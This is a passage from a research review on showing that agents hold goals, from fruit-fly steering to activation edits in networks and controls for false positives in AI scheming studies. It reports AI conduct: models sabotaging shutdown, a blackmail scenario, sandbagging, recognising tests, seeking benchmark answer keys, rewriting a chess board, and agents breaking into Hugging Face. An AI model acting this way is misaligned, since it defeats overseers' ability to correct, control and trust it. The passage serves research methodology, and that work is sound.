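After Menon and colleagues rewrote a trading agent's instructions, some models kept seeking profit, either as an end or out of routine. Further behavioural tests could help determine which, but they would not show what inside the agent selects its end. An experimenter who can intervene inside the subject can instead find the internal state that seems to encode the goal and change it, leaving the surroundings as they were. If that state sets the goal, the subject should pursue the new end and work out for itself how to reach it.

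To show that a goal has changed, it is important that the animal or network works out the new means itself. An electric current can make a frog's leg kick without giving the frog the goal of kicking. But if changing one setting inside a frog made it head for a lamp instead of air, from anywhere in the pail and around anything in the way, that would be good evidence that the setting encoded the frog's goal.

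### Decoding a goal and showing that it drives behaviour

*Decoding* a goal means finding activity inside the subject that lets an observer predict the goal. This shows that the subject contains information about the goal, but the subject may not use it. A car's fuel gauge lets the driver predict when the engine will stop, but pushing the needle to "full" won't keep the car going.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, test whether plans decoded from a game-playing network affect its behaviour. They train probes to read possible plans from the network's activity, check whether those plans form and improve as the network computes, then change the plans and see whether behaviour changes to match. As a control, they train probes on the picture of the game board alone. If those did as well, the original probes might be computing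 the plan themselves rather than reading it from the network.

### The direction in which a fruit fly is trying to walk

Two research groups used a similar approach on the fruit fly *Drosophila*. A fly can be induced to walk in a straight line for hundreds of body lengths at a seemingly arbitrary angle to a landmark. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (2024), Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues held flies in place on a floating ball in front of a screen with a blue bar. When the fly turned, the bar moved the way the sun would in the fly's view.

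They recorded from two groups of cells in the central complex, a brain region that insects use for navigation. The EPG cells act as a compass, with a patch of activity that shifts as the fly turns. The FC2 cells also have a patch of activity. While a fly walks straight, its heading and its goal direction are the same, so the researchers could not tell which of the two each patch encodes. They therefore jumped the bar by 90 degrees, which to the fly is like being turned, and held it there for two seconds. The flies typically turned back to their old course. On average, the EPG patch moved by about 90 degrees and the FC2 patch stayed where it was, as expected if it encodes the goal direction.

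These averages come from only 7 per cent of the trials. The researchers kept a trial only if the fly had been walking straight beforehand and returned to within 30 degrees of its old heading, among other conditions. A fly that didn't return might have changed its goal, so the rule was reasonable, but it favours trials that fit the hypothesis. When the researchers dropped those two conditions, 59 per cent of the trials qualified and the results were generally the same.

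To test whether the FC2 patch drives steering, the researchers made the FC2 cells of 16 flies sensitive to light and used a laser to move the patch between two places, for 30 seconds at a time. The places were about half the structure's width apart, so if the full width stands for a full circle, the flies should have switched between nearly opposite headings. On average, the headings they settled on were 166 degrees apart. Ten control flies without the light-sensitive protein showed no such switch.

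Each fly tended to settle on a consistent heading for each place, and flies that started further from the predicted heading took longer to reach it, so the laser was not simply making them turn left or right. The same place gave different headings in different flies, which makes sense because each fly's compass has its own arbitrary offset from the bar.

Steering depends on cells that compare heading with goal. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) models this comparison as adding arrows. The brain makes two copies of the fly's heading, one shifted 67.5 degrees left and the other 67.5 degrees right, and adds the goal direction to each. The longer sum determines which way the fly turns. If all the arrows have length 1, two arrows at an angle *a* add up to a length of 2 cos(*a*/2).

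| The fly faces | Sum with left-shifted copy | Sum with right-shifted copy | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal | 1.66 | 1.66 | None |
| 30° to the right of its goal | 1.89 | 1.32 | Left |
| Directly away from its goal | 1.11 | 1.11 | None |

As the bottom row shows, a fly that steered only in this way could get stuck facing exactly the wrong direction. But real flies turned at least as fast after a 180-degree jump as after a 90-degree one. Westeinde and colleagues found a probable reason in the PFL2 cells, which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal and seem to speed up its turns.

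Both groups also stimulated cells closer to the muscles than FC2, with very different results.

| Cells stimulated | What the fly did |
|---|---|
| FC2, in one place | Turned to a particular heading and tended to keep it |
| PFL3, on one side of the brain | Turned towards that side |
| PFL2 | Turned in a direction that was often unpredictable, and stepped backward if it had been walking forward |

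All three interventions change where the fly goes, but only FC2 stimulation gives it a heading to reach, which makes that experiment the sole evidence for a substituted goal. Westeinde and colleagues inferred each fly's goal from the direction it had been walking and did not change that goal.

Mussells Pires and colleagues also showed that flies can pursue a direction after its cue is gone. They blew air at a fly from one direction for 30 seconds, and the fly turned into the wind. When they then stopped the air and jumped the bar by 180 degrees, flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from. Flies with blocked EPG cells still faced into the wind while it blew but didn't return to its direction afterwards. With roughly 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells blocked, flies returned to about one fewer of the six wind directions tested, about what the researchers' model predicted.

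The goal may still be stored somewhere other than FC2 activity. The patch sometimes drifted although the fly's longer-term course seemed unchanged, and Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that the memory could lie in the strengths of connections to these cells. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* later reported that FC2 cells also signal the direction of an odour plume's edge before the fly returns to it. In the walking experiments, however, the goal was only a direction. Unlike the desert ant's home vector, it included no distance, and there was nothing at the end for the fly to reach.

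### Moving the cheese inside a maze-solving network

Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin in CoinRun, also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. They trained one network only on mazes with the cheese in the five-by-five block at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, this network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two paths split, to predict which it would do. They were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

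About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 grids, called channels, that roughly map onto the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high activity at the cheese's position. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze and checked the network's preferred move where the paths split. Across 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent if it was in the same place, which serves as a control.

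They then raised a single value out of 32,768, at a chosen place in one channel. The network often went towards that place and ignored the real cheese. It had to find its way through the maze to get there, so the edit had not simply dictated its moves. The edit didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well the further the chosen place was from the path to the top-right corner, where the network tended to go anyway.

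They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct path to the chosen place. In mazes 13 squares wide, it averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. These are not arrival rates. At 0.695 per move, a network would follow a ten-move path without a wrong move only about 3 per cent of the time (0.695¹⁰), though it could make a wrong move and still arrive. Real cheese in the chosen place attracted the network more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

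But even a perfect edit to these channels might not change the network's end. The channels track where the cheese is, so editing them may change only where the network goes to get it. Mini and colleagues came closer to changing the end. They recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese, then subtracted that difference while the network ran, which made it less likely to go for the cheese. However, they found that this was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network, and adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more.

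### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

In the game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without any built-in model of what its moves would do. Using probes, they could decode the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off that square. The decoded plans became more accurate when the network had to stand still for five steps before acting.

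Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route to the same end. The network normally takes the short one. They edited its activity so that the squares on the short route carried the probe's pattern for "never", and marked a direction on one square to start the network on the long route. The edit counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. They ran 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, and repeated the edits with random patterns of similar size.

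| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | With random patterns | Box goes the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This amounts to James's barrier test with the barrier placed in the network's plan instead of in the world. The short route was still open, but the network acted as if it were closed and found the rest of the long route itself. The edit changed the means but not the end, since the boxes finished on the targets in both cases.

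Disturbing a network can look like steering it. For the player's route at layer 3, random patterns succeeded 27.8 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 across five sets, so at least one set must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can put the network off it. Random patterns almost never produced the box result at layer 3, so that result is better evidence of steering than the more impressive 98.8 per cent.

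Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar Sokoban network and found channels that can be read as a plan. High activity on a square means that a box there will go in that channel's direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls put negative values into the channels, and these spread back along a blocked path and erase its last steps, so that another path can replace it. When the researchers wiped what these channels had carried over from earlier steps, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the remaining channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

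These edits did not change the targets. To substitute an end in Sokoban, an experimenter would have to edit the channels that hold the targets' locations so that they marked an empty square as a target, then see whether the network pushed a box there. Even this might only make the network represent a target where there is none, as with the cheese. To change the network's goal, the edit would have to make it treat a different kind of object as the place for boxes.

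### Replacing a planned rhyme

Arghal and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that language models also settle on some later words before writing the ones in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) changed one of these planned words. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, they found activity that stood for "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", although that didn't rhyme.

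After the edit, the model wrote a different line in which "green" made sense as the last word, much as the flies turned by whatever amount brought them to their new heading. If the edit had only made "green" more likely, the model could have written it immediately. This is a small goal, though, and the model reaches it within a line.

### When an edit only pushes

Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how often editing a channel could make their network take a different next move. The channels that hold only the next move scored highest, at 99.7 per cent. Channels for the longer-term movement of boxes scored 86.3 per cent, and those for the player's movement 53.2 per cent, partly because the player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. A high success rate is weak evidence that a channel holds a goal, because behaviour is easiest to change just before it happens. The highest-scoring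 channels here are the closest to the network's output and hold no information about later moves.

Running the older behavioural tests on the edited subject is a better way to tell whether the edit gave it a new goal or only pushed its behaviour.

| Test on the edited subject | The edit changed the end | The edit only pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Start it on the other side of the new goal | Sets off in the opposite direction | Sets off in the same direction |
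| Let it reach the new goal | Stops or stays near | Carries on past |
| Put a wall in the way | Goes round | Stays against the wall or drifts along it |
| Knock it off course | Corrects | Carries on from where it is |

The FC2 stimulation does well on the top two rows, since the flies reached a heading from various starting directions and kept it. Suddenly shifting the bar during the stimulation would test the bottom row, because a fly with a new goal should turn back to the substituted heading, not its old one. The edited maze network got through walls that were already there, which is some evidence on the third row. But it always started in the bottom left corner, and starting it in other corners would show whether the edited place attracted it or the edit mostly strengthened its usual drift up and to the right.

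### Goals in several places at once

An edit can also fail when the subject has a goal but stores it in more than one place. If the experimenter changes one copy, the subject may use the others. Mini and colleagues edited 11 channels in their network, but this steered it less well than real cheese did. Arghal and colleagues likewise could not redirect the language model they tested on grids by copying activity at one layer.

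For a language model, one of those copies is usually text. An agent told to cut emissions rereads that instruction at each step, so it can rebuild its goal after an edit to its internal activity wears off. Bush and colleagues met a milder form of this problem in Sokoban, where they renewed the edit to the short route at every step. The experimenter should compare the effects of changing the model's internal activity, changing the instruction, and changing both. If the effect lasts only when the text is changed, the goal is probably kept in the text, much as a slime mould's trail records where it has been. The model would still need some internal state to act on the instruction, but that state might last only one step.

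The subject's condition also affects the result. Flies that were standing still when the FC2 stimulation began took longer to reach the predicted heading or were less likely to reach it. An experimenter who had tested only resting flies might have concluded that these cells have little to do with goals.

### Results for and against a represented end

The best evidence that a subject represents a goal internally would be an edit that makes it pursue a different outcome by means the edit did not specify. The subject should reach the new outcome from several starting points and around new obstacles, and restoring the old state should bring back the old goal. Edits of the same size elsewhere should not have this effect. The experimenter should also check that the edit hasn't just changed the subject's beliefs about its surroundings. The fly experiment meets more of these conditions than the network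 experiments, though for a simpler kind of goal.

If the edited subject makes the same movement wherever it starts and doesn't stop at the supposed goal, the experimenter has found part of what controls its movement, not the goal itself. If the edit has no effect, that counts against the state thought to hold the goal only if the experimenter can show that the edit lasted, reached the parts of the subject that use that state, and covered its other likely copies. The experimenter can also change the goal in the ordinary way, by moving the cheese or rewriting the instruction, and then copy all the resulting activity into a subject whose surroundings have not changed. If that subject still pursues the old outcome, the goal is probably not in the copied activity.

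The subject may also have no stored end and respond only to a present signal, as Pflüger's frog may have responded to the acid. If experimenters removed every internal trace of the outcome they could find and the subject still reached the outcome by new routes, they would have good reason to think it was steering by signals from its surroundings.

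## False positives that trained AI systems produce

Most experimenters can't edit the inside of a commercial AI model, so they usually have to judge its ends from its behaviour. A *false positive* is a result, such as passing a barrier test, that looks like pursuit of the candidate end but has another cause. Animal experiments produce false positives too, as when a rat keeps pressing out of habit for food it no longer wants. AI agents produce more of them, because people write an agent's instructions, its training tasks and the software around it, and any of these can make it persist.

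Examining a model's internals does not eliminate false positives. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception and ran them on honest text that sounded deceptive, such as sarcasm or a deceptive line the model had been asked to translate. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues list four processes that can produce the same behaviour: following an unclear instruction, playing a role, applying a learned rule such as "finish the task", and pursuing a real internal goal. To claim that a model has a real internal goal, an experimenter has to rule out the other three processes and a few other explanations.

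### Persistence from the harness or the prompt

An agent is adding up March's invoices when the folder locks. The log shows several attempts before the agent reads the copies in the archive. Some of those attempts may come from the harness rather than the model, since the harness can retry a failed tool call, restart a stopped model or repeat the goal at every step.

Suppose the model finds the archive on 20 per cent of its attempts and otherwise reports that it couldn't read the files. If the harness answers each such report with an automatic "continue", up to four times, the model gets five attempts. If these are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

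1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Someone who checks only the finished report will think the model reroutes two times in three, but when left to itself it gives up four times in five.

When the software around a model (its harness) keeps it going, the record shows the model repeatedly reporting that it is stuck and the software sending the next message. To remove this effect, the experimenter can run the same model in a bare harness that makes each tool call once, states the goal once and ends the run when the model stops. Running each of two models in both of two harnesses shows whether the persistence depends on the model or the harness. If it depends on the harness, it would be a mistake to credit the model with pursuing the total, though the combined system may still pursue it, and that may be all that matters to someone who has to live with the system.

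A prompt can instruct a model to persist. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, quote a study that told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered. A model that keeps trying after such an instruction may only be obeying it. If so, it should persist less without the instruction, and just as much when the prompt names a different goal. The experimenter can test this by running the task without the instruction, and by attaching the instruction to a trivial goal, such as alphabetizing the invoice file names.

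Whether a result is a false positive depends on the claim it is used to support. An agent told to find March's total may really pursue that total for as long as the instruction is in its record, and a barrier test can show this. The same result is a false positive if the experimenter concludes that the model keeps that goal from one task to the next.

### Recovery routines and conspicuous exits

Developers often train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, many of which involve errors along the way. An agent could learn from this to try another tool whenever one fails, whatever the task is. It would then seem to pursue every assigned outcome as a goal. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR reported that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks to complete them or appear to do so. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew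 of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This pattern fits agents that have learned to complete whatever task they are given, although METR did not test whether they had learned a general routine for recovering from errors.

An agent running such a routine will also repair things it has no use for. The experimenter can ask the invoice agent to add the company logo to the report, cancel that request once the agent has started, and then lock the logo file. If the agent looks for another copy, it is responding to the error, not to a need for the logo. If it does this about as often as it looks for copies of the locked invoices, its search for the invoices is weak evidence of an end. The evidence is much stronger if the agent drops the logo but still looks for the invoices.

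The scenario itself may also suggest the workaround. When the locked folder sits next to one called "March invoices backup", the agent has little else to try. A similar cue probably led the language model to pick up a useless key on a grid. Summerfield and colleagues find a more serious example in Anthropic's blackmail study, in which an AI assistant for a fictional company learned that an employee who might block its objective was having an affair. Anthropic acknowledged in the study's supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the objective and put strong pressure on the model.

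An agent that produces this false positive takes the exit even when nothing blocks the usual route, or when the exit leads nowhere. Showing the same exit to the unblocked copies of the agent lets the experimenter count how often they use it anyway. Decoys also help. If there are four equally prominent archives and only one holds the March data, an agent that merely opens whatever looks like a backup will open the right one first about a quarter of the time. An agent that is looking for the March data should do better if the names or dates allow it, and should leave the wrong archives quickly.

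### Stories, roles and the ape-language comparison

Language models learn from human writing that includes many thrillers, so if an experiment reads like a thriller, the model may continue the plot. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make this point as part of a wider criticism of research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend.

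They compare it with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee raised by Allen and Beatrix Gardner, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000 signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He recorded and statistically analysed every exchange between Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see. Nim's apparent sentences also lacked grammar, and one of them, 16 signs long, only asked for an orange over and over. The horse Clever Hans had fooled people similarly early in the twentieth century. He tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, but he stopped when he noticed a change in his trainer's breathing.

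Summerfield and colleagues fault the ape language studies for hype, researchers with a stake in the answer, reliance on anecdotes without controls, and the lack of an agreed account of what would count as language. They see similar faults in work on AI scheming. Their best-known example is the report that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and lied to him by claiming to be blind. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit to the model and did the browsing for it. In a study of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, models gave wrong answers after the experimenters had told them to, which an obedient model would also do.

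Nim would not sign unless someone engaged with him, and a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. In both cases the experimenter has to provoke the behaviour, and may cue the answer in doing so. The comparison is therefore directly relevant to barrier tests, whether or not one accepts what Summerfield and colleagues say about the motives of AI safety researchers.

One suggested control is to keep the structure of the conflict and change the story. A model that has been told to recommend dessert A, and then learns that dessert B is better, may waver. This is harmless, but many scheming experiments have the same structure. If a model wavers as often over desserts as over something sinister, the conflict between its instructions explains the result.

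If a model behaves worse in the sinister version, either the drama or a real goal could explain the difference. A further version can help tell them apart by keeping the drama and removing the benefit. In the blackmail scenario, for example, the employee could already have lost the power to block anything. A model pursuing its objective would then have no reason to blackmail him, but one playing the villain might do it anyway. This is outcome devaluation applied to one step of a plan.

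### Replies to the criticism

Some of the criticised researchers accept much of what Summerfield and colleagues say about controls, but argue that the need for them depends on the question. Someone who wants to show a developer that its safety training has a gap needs only one bad answer, obtained by any means. A study of how inclined a model is to misbehave needs good controls, because a prompt can produce almost any inclination. Summerfield and colleagues answered an earlier form of this objection with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out, since one bad call doesn't show whether the player cheats. Both sides are right about their own case, and a test for ends needs good controls because it is meant to find out what the agent tends to pursue.

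The same researchers reject the advice to avoid words like "wants" and "pretends". In reply to Summerfield and colleagues, who liken a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one, they argue that the character may still have beliefs and goals, and that the character most people meet is the default assistant. That seems fair, and it limits the false positive to cases where the model is playing a different character from the one the conclusion is about. Testing the model with no assigned character, as an ordinary user would meet it, deals with this better than banning the words does.

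Others worry about the harm that waiting could do. Gupta and colleagues discuss the argument that demands for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after their harms were apparent. They reply that it can be right to act on weak evidence but not to describe it as strong. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, concedes that experiments are not very realistic and may show what models can do when prompted instead of what they tend to do, but still concludes that the research points to concerning behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues themselves grant that the ape comparison fails in one respect, because chimpanzees were not getting more capable every few months.

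### The 2025 dispute over shutdown

A single sentence in a prompt can greatly affect what a model does, as a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research shows. Palisade, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models, particularly OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown and kept working. o3 sometimes did so even when told in advance to allow the shutdown. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as an investigation of self-preservation.

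The interpretability team at Google DeepMind thought the instructions were unclear. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they rebuilt the experiment for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the shutdown notice, so a model that looked around before complying counted as a failure. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as failure, so DeepMind's compliance rates are lower than Palisade's method would give. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

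| Version of the experiment | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task, with no earlier mention of it | 7% |
| Model told beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Model also told that this takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and told that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

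In the version with the 7 per cent result, nobody had told the model to allow the shutdown, so the other 93 per cent of runs were not disobedience. Some of them were attempts to hand in its answers early. The failures that need explaining are the 16 per cent in the second row. With the clarified instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also stopped resisting, in 500 runs each.

DeepMind says the model had two instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and didn't know which took priority. A commenter on the post objected that the second version was not very ambiguous, arguing that if a teacher sets a quiz and says to let anyone who asks take your pen, few people would hide the pen. A reply compared the test to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game early might assume the announcement is part of the puzzle. The model considered this possibility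 in 33 per cent of the failed runs in the first version and 89 per cent in the second. Gemini itself judged the runs, and people checked a sample. The figures would be more informative if the team had also reported how often the model did so in runs where it complied.

The last row of the table is the most informative. While the maths is unfinished, "finish the maths" and "stay switched on" predict the same behaviour, as "get the coin" and "run right" do in CoinRun. Once the answers are in, only a model whose goal is to stay on still has a reason to resist. In that case, all three models complied every time. So the models that resisted earlier got round an obstacle, but probably to finish the task, with staying on as a means.

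The models may still have a preference for staying on. Since the shutdown was itself an instruction, models with a weak preference could have obeyed it every time. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could also be as high as about 0.3 per cent. Palisade found in a follow-up that clarifying the prompt did not completely remove the resistance, and the DeepMind team also found Palisade's prompts less effective than their own. Another commenter cited a version of Anthropic's blackmail study in which most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and faced only replacement. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

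Commenters on the post disagreed partly about what would count as worrying. Some held that any capable agent with a goal will see that shutdown prevents it from reaching that goal, so the result is what people who fear power-seeking AI would expect, whether or not the model values survival for its own sake. Others thought it matters a great deal whether the goal came from the prompt, because another sentence in the prompt can then override it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the evidence for self-preservation may not yet distinguish it from unclear instructions or incentives to finish the task. One way to separate these would be to shut the model down midway while telling it that another system will finish the problems. The model would then no longer need to resist shutdown to get the task done, but it would still have a reason to resist if it valued survival.

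### Models that recognise a test

The DeepMind team also saw signs that Gemini had detected it was in a simulation. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and it means the experimenter must consider another rival end, which is to do whatever the test seems designed to elicit.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 413 written records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked it questions such as whether the record came from an evaluation. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and within each family of commercial models the newest did best.

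A model that can tell, when asked, whether a record comes from a test may still not notice a test while working. Summerfield and colleagues had already raised this objection to an earlier study, noting that a network that can sort pictures into indoor and outdoor scenes does not thereby know whether its own computer is indoors. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, which holds only if the models answer honestly. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning can give too low a figure, because the model may notice a test without saying so.

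According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen ran six models on a test of whether a model respects warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. In 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they suspected a test more often there.

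Models' success depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of the runs in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent of those in which they guessed that they should resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The tests were matched only approximately with real cases, and the sample of six models was small.

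Other studies disagree about the size and direction of the effect that test awareness has on behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing a model's awareness of a test shifted its safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that saying "this is a test" has little effect on what reasoning models do, and another that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it vary independently. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to the belief that a test is about ability.

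For barrier tests the main difficulty is that the obstacle itself can give the test away. Infobae reports that OpenAI's stronger models notice invented data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A locked folder with a convenient archive next to it is just such an obstacle. A sham change cancels the effect only if it looks equally contrived and suggests the same purpose. Suppose the real obstacle leads 25 per cent more of the runs than the sham does to guess the right purpose instead of the wrong one. If the gap in OpenAI's data is due to the guess, success would then rise by

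0.25 × (61.3 − 22.8) ≈ 10 points

without any difference in what the agent was after.

Even when a model recognises that it is being tested, a large difference in its behaviour between runs that need a detour and runs that don't is still evidence about how it behaves in that setting, if the runs look alike to it. But recognition weakens inferences from the test to ordinary use, and researchers cannot correct for this by assuming that models always behave their best when watched. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

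Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic builds scenarios from real records. Experimenters can do the same and use obstacles that already occur in those records, such as expired passwords. OpenAI found that models can still recognize such scenarios as tests if the simulated tools reply inconsistently. The experimenter should therefore also show the finished records to fresh copies of the model, ask whether each looks like a test and what it is testing, and compare the answers for the real and the sham change.

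### Pursuing the score

An agent may also pursue a task's score instead of the outcome the score is meant to measure. Summerfield and colleagues cite a large literature on agents that exploit badly specified rewards in training, and a model that recognises a benchmark has evidence that its answers are scored. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, during a test of finding obscure facts online, identified the benchmark and looked for the answer key.

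This would be a clear pass on a barrier test, since the ordinary route was hard and the model found another. Using the answer key rules out "do the research" as the model's end, but not "give the correct answer", because a key is a good source of correct answers. The model also checked the answer against the original references, which suggests that it cared at least partly about being right, or about being marked right. A key with a known mistake would help to tell which, since an agent seeking the truth should reject the mistake after checking, while an agent seeking a high score should copy it.

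Even when a system is clearly pursuing a goal, observers can easily mistake what that goal is. OpenAI reported that the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to steal a benchmark's solutions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). But METR's investigation in August concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked (noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*).

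An agent pursuing a score works on whatever the grader checks. In the invoice task, the experimenter can let the agent see a checking program that accepts any number in the right cell, then lock the folder of invoices. An agent pursuing the score can type in a plausible figure, while one pursuing the total still has to find the invoices. The experimenter should judge the outcome by something the agent can't see, such as the true total stored on another machine.

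### A checklist

The experimenter's scoring can also create false positives. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. However, the study also counted unexpected moves as "hacks", and these may just be bad moves. Gupta and colleagues had different AI judges mark the same answers for misaligned content, and the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent depending on the judge and on whether borderline marks counted.

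It makes sense to start with the causes that can be checked without new runs, by reading exactly what the model received from the harness and the prompt. Checking the others takes extra groups of runs, and an experimenter who can't run them all should choose the controls for the causes most likely to produce the observed result.

| Possible cause | What gives it away | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The harness retries or repeats the goal | The model keeps stopping and software restarts it | Bare harness; two models in two harnesses |
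| The prompt orders persistence | Persistence falls when the order goes | Neutral prompt; same order with a trivial goal |
| Unclear instructions | One clarifying sentence changes the result | State which instruction comes first; move the conflict to after the task |
| Learned recovery routine | The agent repairs things it doesn't need | Cancel a subtask, then block it |
| Conspicuous alternative | The agent takes it when nothing is blocked | Same exit in unblocked runs; decoy exits |
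| Story or role | Behaviour follows the drama even when it gains nothing | Dull story with the same structure; same story without the benefit; no assigned character |
| Recognising a test | The real change looks more like a test than the sham | Obstacles from real records; ask fresh copies what each record seems to test |
| Pursuing the score | Effort goes to whatever the grader checks | Flawed visible grader; hidden measure of the outcome |
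| Faulty scoring | The rate depends on the judge or the definition | Fix the definition beforehand; have people check a sample |

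## Telling weak goals from low ability and high cost

Controls for false positives don't prevent the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a subject lacks a goal because it gave up. An agent that stops when the invoice folder locks may have a weak goal of finding the March total. But it may also be bad at searching archives, or the search may use up steps it needs for other work.

### Two agents that quit at the same price

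Suppose a subject continues after a setback only if

p × V > c

where p is its chance of success if it continues, V is what the outcome is worth to it, and c is the cost of trying. Agent B is good at the detour but has little use for the outcome. Agent C is bad at the detour and values the outcome highly.

| | p | V | p × V | At a cost of 3 | At a cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | Continues | Gives up |
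| Agent C | 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 | Continues | Gives up |

B and C have equally strong goals if judged by their persistence, but C values the outcome two and a half times as much as B does. At a cost of 3.55, B would persist longer than C.

To separate them, the experimenter first measures p by setting the detour as a separate task, for instance by asking fresh copies of each agent only to find the March invoices in the archive. The experimenter then returns to the original task and raises the cost until each agent gives up. An agent gives up when the cost reaches p × V, so dividing that cost by p gives V. Both agents here quit at a cost between 3 and 4, so B's V must lie between 3/0.9 and 4/0.9, or 3.3 and 4.4, and C's between 3/0.35 and 4/0.35, or 8.6 and 11.4. These ranges don't overlap, so C's V must be higher even though we don't know exactly where either agent quit.

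A rough estimate of p is enough here. If C managed the detour in 7 of 20 attempts, the standard error is about 0.11. Even if C's true rate were one standard error higher, at 0.46, its V would be at least 6.5, still well above B's.

Another solution is to make success depend on chance instead of skill. Suppose pressing a button opens the archive with a probability q that the experimenter sets and announces. If pressing costs 3, B should press only when q is above 0.75, and C whenever q is above 0.3. At q = 0.5, only C should press, so the experimenter can tell the two agents apart without measuring their skill.

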